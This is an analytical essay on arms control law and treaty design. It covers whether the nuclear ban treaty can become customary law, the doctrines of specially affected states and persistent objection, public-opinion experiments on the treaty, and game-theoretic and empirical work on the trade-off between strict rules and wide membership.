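Another obstacle is that the Court gave no weight to boundaries drawn by parties to the 1958 convention, because those states were presumably just applying it. The same reasoning would remove most of the evidence for a customary nuclear ban. The ban treaty's 75 parties have promised to do without nuclear weapons, and nearly every other non-nuclear state has made the same promise under the NPT. Since these states are keeping their treaties, their restraint is poor evidence that they would feel bound without them.

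### Who is "specially affected"?

The Court did not define "specially affected", and the outcome for the nuclear ban depends on what it means. In 1995 the United States told the Court that no customary rule could form over the objection of the nuclear-weapon states, because their interests were the most specially affected. Britain also counted the states that host the weapons. Under this reading, the states that hold a technology would control any general law on it.

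Heller (2018) records both positions in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* and argues that a coherent version of the doctrine of specially affected states would give significant power to states in the Global South. Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, also sees the doctrine as a way to amplify their voices. Rietiker applies it to the ban on nuclear weapons, writing that non-nuclear states have a particular interest in the rule because their populations have lived for decades with the risk of a nuclear war they could not prevent.

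*Can Five Treaty Violators and Two Non-Parties Keep a Treaty Rule from Becoming Custom?* (Arms Control Law, 2014), a reply to another lawyer about the NPT's disarmament duty, would limit the doctrine to subjects on which only some states can act at all. It argues that disarmament is not such a subject, because several states have started nuclear weapons programmes and given them up. The argument is fair for disarmament but weaker for a rule against keeping an arsenal, because South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them.

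The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) supports both sides in part. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts that studies and develops international law, calls the practice of specially affected states "an indispensable factor". These are the states most involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule, and the Commission says the term does not refer to power. For foreign investment, it would consider both the countries that receive the money and those that send it. By analogy, a rule on nuclear weapons should take account of the countries where the weapons would land or have already exploded, as well as those that own them.

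This reading improves the standing of non-nuclear states but does not make the ban customary law. Even if nuclear and non-nuclear states are both specially affected, they disagree, so the practice is not uniform. Stanislau Lashkevich proposes a compromise in *Beyond Headcounts* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). He would give extra weight to states with open, sustained experience of the activity, but only where several of them share a view, so that no single state has a veto. This would make a difference on many questions, but it makes little on nuclear weapons because all nine states that own them act alike.

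### The 1996 opinion and the 2017 statement

The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its 1996 advisory opinion the Court held, by eleven votes to three, that neither treaties nor custom contained a complete and universal ban. A series of Assembly resolutions had called the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but many states had voted against them or abstained. The Court saw a "nascent *opinio juris*" in favour of a ban, held back by the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence".

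Heller thinks that last phrase might allude to specially affected states, since only nuclear powers can practise deterrence, but says nobody can be certain. Two dissenting judges criticised their colleagues for not treating all states as specially affected.

A court using the same reasoning today would probably reach the same result. The 2017 vote by 122 states for a ban is stronger evidence of legal belief than the old resolutions, because those states were adopting a treaty text. But the practice of deterrence has not weakened, and states under American protection have become warier of the treaty.

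The boycotters also rejected in advance any claim that the ban contributed to customary law. The United States, Britain and France did so in a joint statement in July 2017, and India and Pakistan took the same position that year. Russia and China joined the three Western states in a similar statement in October 2018. Rietiker reads the July 2017 statement as an attempt to qualify under the persistent objector rule, which exempts a state from a customary rule if it opposes the rule while it is forming and keeps opposing it. The Court recognised the idea in 1951, when it said that a supposed ten-mile limit on closing off bays could not apply to Norway, which had always resisted it.

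If the nuclear powers are specially affected and their dissent stops a rule from forming, no customary rule binds any state, including non-nuclear states that never joined the ban. Persistent objection, by contrast, exempts only the objectors, as Rietiker points out, and the rule can still form and bind other states. A state must also say that it objects. According to the Commission, silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a response. A government that declares its boycott and gives legal reasons is therefore better protected than one that stays away without explanation.

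Rietiker also points out that no state can exempt itself by objecting to a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside, such as the prohibition of genocide. He argues that using nuclear weapons could violate such norms. That is plausible for an attack on a city, but the argument is much harder to extend to possession, and a prohibition on possession is mainly what the ban adds to existing law. The nuclear powers' use of these weapons was already subject to legal limits. The Court found in 1996 that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons and that their use would generally violate it. The second finding passed on the president's casting vote after a seven-to-seven tie, and the Court could not decide whether use would be lawful for a state whose survival was at stake.

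### What people believe

The discussion so far concerns a forum's right to make rules. Surveys can measure whether people believe a forum has that right, but researchers have rarely surveyed people about this in the case of a boycott.

The closest general evidence comes from survey experiments that Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg published in 2021, with almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants read praise or criticism of one of five international organisations. Statements from national governments and campaign groups changed opinions more than statements from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. It made little difference whether the criticism concerned procedure or results. This suggests that a government that boycotts and denounces a forum could do more damage to the forum's public standing than the forum could repair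 by defending itself. The effects appeared less often for the United Nations and the European Union than for the other three organisations, so a UN forum may be somewhat harder to discredit.

Who takes part also seems to matter. In experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found in 2013 that people preferred climate agreements that included more countries. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer reported the same year that involving civil society groups made the public see global climate policy as more legitimate. Campaigners at a nuclear ban conference may therefore partly make up for the absence of major powers, though findings about climate policy may not apply to weapons.

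Baron, Gibbons and Herzog ran parallel experiments on the nuclear ban in Japan and the United States. For the Japanese study, *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), they surveyed 1,333 people online in August 2019. Everyone read a summary of the treaty, and 260 people then said whether Japan should join. Of these, 75 percent said yes, 17.7 percent no, and the rest were undecided. The others first read one of four arguments against joining: that the treaty would undermine American protection, that it had no effective means of verification, that it could damage the NPT, or that 74 percent of other respondents opposed it. The researchers had invented the last claim and told participants so afterwards.

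None of the arguments had a significant effect. Support stayed between 72 and 75 percent in every group. With about 265 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a five-point change but would have detected a large one. The survey also began on the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, which may have raised support. A poll by the broadcaster NHK the same year found 65.9 percent in favour of joining.

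Americans were much easier to persuade. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, studied 1,219 Americans and found that official criticism on security and institutional grounds was the most effective at turning people against the treaty. According to the Japanese paper, each of those two arguments reduced support by nearly 20 percentage points. Daarstad, Park and Balogh reproduced the main result from the original data and also found that the security argument had more effect on women and the institutional one on men.

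These experiments measured support for joining, which is not the same as legitimacy. A person might think the 2017 conference had every right to write the treaty and still want to keep nuclear weapons. No group read that the nuclear powers had stayed away, so the results cannot show how much absence alone matters. They do show that a boycotter's arguments can persuade its own public but not an ally's. Chu (2025) offers a possible reason. In his theory, international institutions make a policy look legitimate by signalling what a person's own political community approves of. He tested the theory on humanitarian wars and NATO, but if it applies here, an American boycott would damage a forum's legitimacy most among people who see the United States as part of their own group.

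Public support has not changed Japanese policy. Baron and colleagues suggested that a future government might send a delegation to the treaty's first meeting as a concession to public opinion, but Japan sent none then or in 2026. Officials' beliefs may matter more than voters' to a forum's survival.

### When attending costs legitimacy

Buchanan and Keohane describe two institutions that influential members damaged from inside. The UN replaced its Commission on Human Rights in 2006, after the commission had lost its credibility because governments that notoriously abused human rights sat on it. Libya had chaired it in 2003. They also cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons.

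Their integrity test is the relevant one when a power attends talks in order to block them. They presume an institution illegitimate if its procedures predictably defeat the goals that justify its existence. The CCW's consensus rule, which let Russia strike "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate on autonomous weapons, looks like such a procedure. A defender of the CCW would answer that every party accepted the rule when it joined, and that parties have reached agreement under it before, on blinding lasers, so it does not predictably fail. This defence weakens with each review conference that ends without a rule on autonomous weapons.

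The forum also takes the blame for obstruction, since the public sees the whole body fail and may not know which delegation was responsible. Closed meetings make this worse. So do attempts to limit observers' rights, such as Russia's in Geneva, because Buchanan and Keohane's account of legitimacy relies on outsiders to find out what an institution is doing and hold it to account.

It is harder to judge how signing an empty text affects legitimacy. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration on AI, which requires almost nothing of either. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the endorsements add little to the summit's normative legitimacy because the benefit is small. They could still add to its reputation if people assume that 90 governments would not sign something meaningless. The public would then trust the summit more than it deserved, and its host would have less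 reason to ask for more next time. Nobody appears to have tested whether the public reacts this way, but Dellmuth and Tallberg's finding that praise persuades less than criticism suggests that the effect would be modest.

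## Is a strict agreement among few better than a weak one among many?

A strict agreement among a few states achieves more than a weak one among many if the few own much of the technology and would otherwise have kept it. Negotiators often cannot get both strict rules and wide membership, because the governments least willing to change will join only if the rules are loose. Scholars call this the trade-off between depth and participation. They have studied it mostly in pollution and trade treaties, where the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. It is probably stronger for weapons bans.

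### A hundred weapons

An agreement's direct effect is its coverage multiplied by its depth, adjusted for cheating and for how outsiders respond.

| Agreement | Coverage | Depth | Compliance | Extra weapons built by outsiders | Net weapons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban, accepted by the holders of 30 | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 30 |
| The same ban, with some cheating | 30% | 100% | 90% | 0 | 27 |
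| The same ban, with cheating and a reaction | 30% | 100% | 90% | 14 | 13 |
| 10% cut, accepted by every holder | 100% | 10% | 100% | 0 | 10 |
| The same cut, half carried out | 100% | 10% | 50% | 0 | 5 |
| Total ban, accepted by no holder | 0% | 100% on paper | Not applicable | 0 | 0 |

The narrow ban does better than the broad cut in most of these cases, but it could lose that advantage if outsiders build more. In the third row the outsiders, who hold 70 weapons, build 20 percent more than they otherwise would have. If they built 39 percent more, the ban would leave the world with more weapons than before. Only growth that the ban causes counts against it, so China's build-up since 2017 doesn't count against the nuclear ban unless the ban helped cause it, which seems unlikely.

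The table also assumes that the members would have kept all 30 weapons. If they had planned to scrap 20 anyway, the ban removes only ten, the same number as the 10 percent cut.

A ban that no holder accepts can work only indirectly, through stigma, banks refusing to finance producers, allies refusing to host the weapons, or holders joining later. To match the 10 percent cut, those pressures would have to make outsiders give up ten weapons. For the nuclear ban, the nine nuclear-armed states would have to give up about 1,200 warheads they would otherwise have kept, and nothing in their arsenals so far suggests an effect of that size.

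Coverage can be hard to measure even after a treaty is in force. Based on the old estimate of non-members' stockpiles, members of the mine ban treaty destroyed about a quarter of the world's mines. Correcting only China's figure raises that share to about half.

### Easy rules and good compliance

Members of the mine ban have mostly kept their promises, but a good compliance record does not show that a treaty changed much. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise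 choose their commitments, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

Downs and his co-authors argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, two countries each start with a tariff of 100 percent. If they agree to cut their tariffs by 5 percent, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to suspend the deal for two periods. But even a threat to end the deal forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the numbers chosen for the example, but the pattern is more general.

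By their account, several famous arms agreements were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish those under construction. The 1979 SALT II agreement allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required more of its members, and they cheated more. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent heavier than announced.

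The treaties that ended the Cold War are harder to fit into this argument. The 1991 START agreement cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent without any penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the old arms race is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. That is plausible, but a deep treaty is easy to explain away when nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Downs and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether states must choose between strict rules and wide membership.

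### Barrett's five countries

The economist Scott Barrett gives a reason to expect a trade-off between how strict a treaty is and how many states join it. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving and the others are willing to carry out their threats against a member that leaves. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, works through an example with five identical countries. A country that cuts its pollution pays 4, and its cut is worth 3 to every country, including itself.

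| Countries that cut | Payoff to each that cuts | Payoff to each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

The five countries would together be best off if all of them cut, with a total payoff of 55. But a treaty can keep only two of them as members. If one of the two left, the other would lose 1 by cutting alone, so it would stop too, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 2. A third country gets 5 if it joins and 6 if it stays out, so it stays out. The total is then 22, with 6 for each of the three outsiders and 2 for each member.

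A treaty can hold far more countries when each has little to gain. Suppose there are 150 countries, and each cut costs the country making it 149 and benefits every country by 1. If all 150 cut, each has a net gain of 1. If one leaves, the other 149 only break even and have no reason to continue. Every country knows that its departure would end the treaty, so all of them stay, but together they pay 22,350 for a net gain of 150. Barrett concludes that treaties can sustain full cooperation only when the total gain from it is small.

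Real countries differ, and most can make a partial effort. Negotiators can also change the payoffs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in them between members and non-members. Barrett credits these restrictions with deterring free riders and notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had nothing similar.

Weaker rules may sometimes be better. Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* shows that countries often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty that everyone joins than with a strict one that few join. Finus and Maus's *Modesty may pay!* reaches a similar result for pollution targets, though modest targets still fall short of the best possible outcome.

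The theory is more encouraging about problems that involve only a few countries. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* gives the example of the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, a successful agreement among just four countries. By this reasoning, a strict agreement among the nine nuclear-armed states could do a great deal, but none of them is among the 75 states in the nuclear ban. Disarmament is also harder than pollution control in one way. A country that stays out of a pollution treaty benefits from cleaner air without cutting its own emissions, but a country that keeps its weapons while its rivals disarm also gains power over them.

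### Gilligan's way out

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) argues that the trade-off between strict rules and wide membership often comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. Gilligan was replying to a paper by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom in which members vote on a single standard. If eleven countries vote, the sixth most willing decides the result, so leaving out the reluctant ones produces a stricter rule. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, set different targets for different countries.

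Gilligan's own example also has five countries. Without a treaty, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2.

| | Four-country treaty | Five-country treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Country that proposes the treaty | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three light polluters | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Heavy polluter | 2.00 (outside) | 1.34 |
| Total | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The heavy polluter cuts by only a third, but this benefits the others enough that three of them agree to much deeper cuts. The broader treaty is also deeper, except for the country that made the proposal.

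Gilligan assumes that if any invited country refuses, there is no treaty that round. This assumption matters because the heavy polluter in the example would prefer to stay outside while the others cut their pollution. The assumption did not hold for the bans on mines and nuclear weapons, because the governments negotiating them could go ahead without the countries that had the weapons, and those countries knew it.

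A total ban is also the clearest case of an identical policy, since the limit is zero for everyone. In 1997 the American delegation asked for an exception for mines in Korea, and the conference refused. On Gilligan's reasoning that may have been a mistake, since a treaty with the exception might have covered more mines. But the model does not account for the further exceptions that other governments would have sought, or for the weaker stigma, since it is harder to shame a state for using a weapon that the treaty lets another state keep.

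The NPT has the kind of design Gilligan recommends, with looser rules for five states than for the rest. This unequal treatment has drawn lasting complaints, which eventually helped to produce the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

### What 211 treaties show

The largest test of the trade-off comes from environmental law. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, collected 211 global environmental treaties and protocols and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006. They recorded from the texts whether each agreement had certain features, and controlled for its subject and how long it had been open for ratification.

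| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |
| Aid available to all members | +79% |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% |

Precise targets put countries off joining, as the trade-off implies, but monitoring and enforcement did not. The study concluded that negotiators do not always have to weaken a treaty to gain members. The main results held separately for richer and poorer countries, larger and smaller ones, and democracies and autocracies.

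Bernauer and colleagues think they probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter countries from ratifying. They note that the monitoring and enforcement provisions in most of these treaties may be too weak to discourage anyone, and that governments may have softened a text before opening it for ratification or never negotiated on the hardest problems. The figure for aid also needs caution, because negotiators are most likely to offer aid in treaties that they already want poor countries to join.

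A further problem for arms control is that the number of ratifications doesn't measure how much of the weaponry a treaty covers. A treaty could offer generous aid and gain a hundred members, none of which has the weapons it restricts. The finding about aid does help explain why countries with many minefields joined the mine ban, since membership brought money for clearance.

Other studies give mixed evidence of a trade-off between strictness and membership. Kassab and Zaki (2025), in *Agree to disagree?*, examined five climate agreements from 1995 to 2018 and found that vague wording generally made countries less willing to ratify and was associated with higher emissions afterwards. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, measures depth by how much membership increased trade, and finds that this effect shrank as the system grew. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth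 trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off appears when a large group founds a trade agreement but not in later agreements that build on it. None of these studies covers weapons or AI.

### Holders that joined late

A narrow agreement looks much better if the holders eventually join. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* describes a mathematical model in which a coalition that starts small can grow over time, and finds that narrow, deep agreements can last longer than broad, shallow ones. In several arms control cases, holders joined late, and what they had to give up varied widely.

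France and China stayed out of the NPT for more than twenty years before joining in 1992. China had attacked the treaty as a device to protect the superpowers' monopoly, while France had said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member. The Gulf War of 1991 had exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme and made governments more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. By then the Cold War was over, and China was trying to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. South Africa's accession in July 1991 also made the two countries look more isolated.

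France and China did not have to give up any warheads to join the NPT. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states those that tested a device before 1967, which both had done, and both went on testing until 1996. They did accept duties not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate on disarmament. Their accession shows that outsiders can change their minds about a treaty that lets them keep their arsenals, but this is only weak evidence that nuclear-armed states will one day join a ban.

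Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up much more. When the Soviet Union broke up, more than 3,000 of its long-range warheads were on their territory, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. All three joined the NPT as non-nuclear states by the end of 1994 and sent the warheads to Russia. In return, Ukraine received American money, reactor fuel, and security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. These incentives fit Bernauer and colleagues' findings about aid. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine makes it unlikely that another state would accept the same bargain.

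The United States signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but did not ratify it until 1975. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States reserved the right to reply in kind to a chemical attack. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but joined in 2020, after the Trump administration had said that the United States would never ratify it. China already controlled its arms exports, and joining let it present itself as more responsible than the United States.

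In most of these cases, the state that held the weapon joined after it lost interest in the weapon or when the rules did not threaten its plans. Stigma may have reduced its interest, especially in biological weapons, but the treaty did not force it to make a change it strongly opposed.

### Strict because the powers were absent, or absent because it was strict?

The strictest treaties in these comparisons lack the major powers, but the powers' absence may not be the reason for the strictness. The powers may stay away because they expect strict rules. A determined group of sponsors could also cause both, by insisting on a total ban and accepting that some states will not take part.

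Comparing pairs of forums on the same subject helps to separate these explanations, because the weapon and many of the delegations stay the same.

| Subject | The two forums | What the pair can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | CCW protocol of 1996, by consensus; Ottawa treaty of 1997, under a two-thirds rule | Without a veto, governments that had accepted limits could agree on a ban | That American absence made the ban strict, since the United States attended the final talks |
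| Cluster munitions | Ban of 2008; weaker CCW draft, blocked in 2011 | Members of a strict treaty can stop a weaker one | Whether the weaker rules would have reduced use |
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly votes from 2023; CCW mandate of 2026 | A majority asks for more when nobody has a veto | The effect of absence, since the powers take part in both |
| AI summits | Paris, 2025; New Delhi, 2026 | The same American president may refuse one text and accept another | The effect of depth, since neither text obliges anyone to act |

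The sponsors of the mine and nuclear talks had committed themselves to a total ban before negotiations began, so they had largely settled how strict the treaties would be. The major powers' absence was therefore more a result of the expected rules than a cause of them, although the nuclear powers' earlier refusal to attend the humanitarian conferences had probably hardened the sponsors' position.

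Absence did affect some details. For example, the nuclear ban has no clause on joint operations like the one in the cluster munition ban. But the comparison is imperfect, because a government might accept an ally's cluster shells more readily than its nuclear weapons.

In 2013 the Arms Trade Treaty failed under consensus, and the General Assembly then adopted the same text by vote. This is the cleanest comparison because the terms did not change, so the voting rule explains the different outcome. However, negotiators had written the text for a consensus conference, so it already contained compromises meant to satisfy the major exporters. The United States voted for it, and Russia and China abstained. A text written from the start for a majority vote might have been stricter and might have lost the support of more major exporters.
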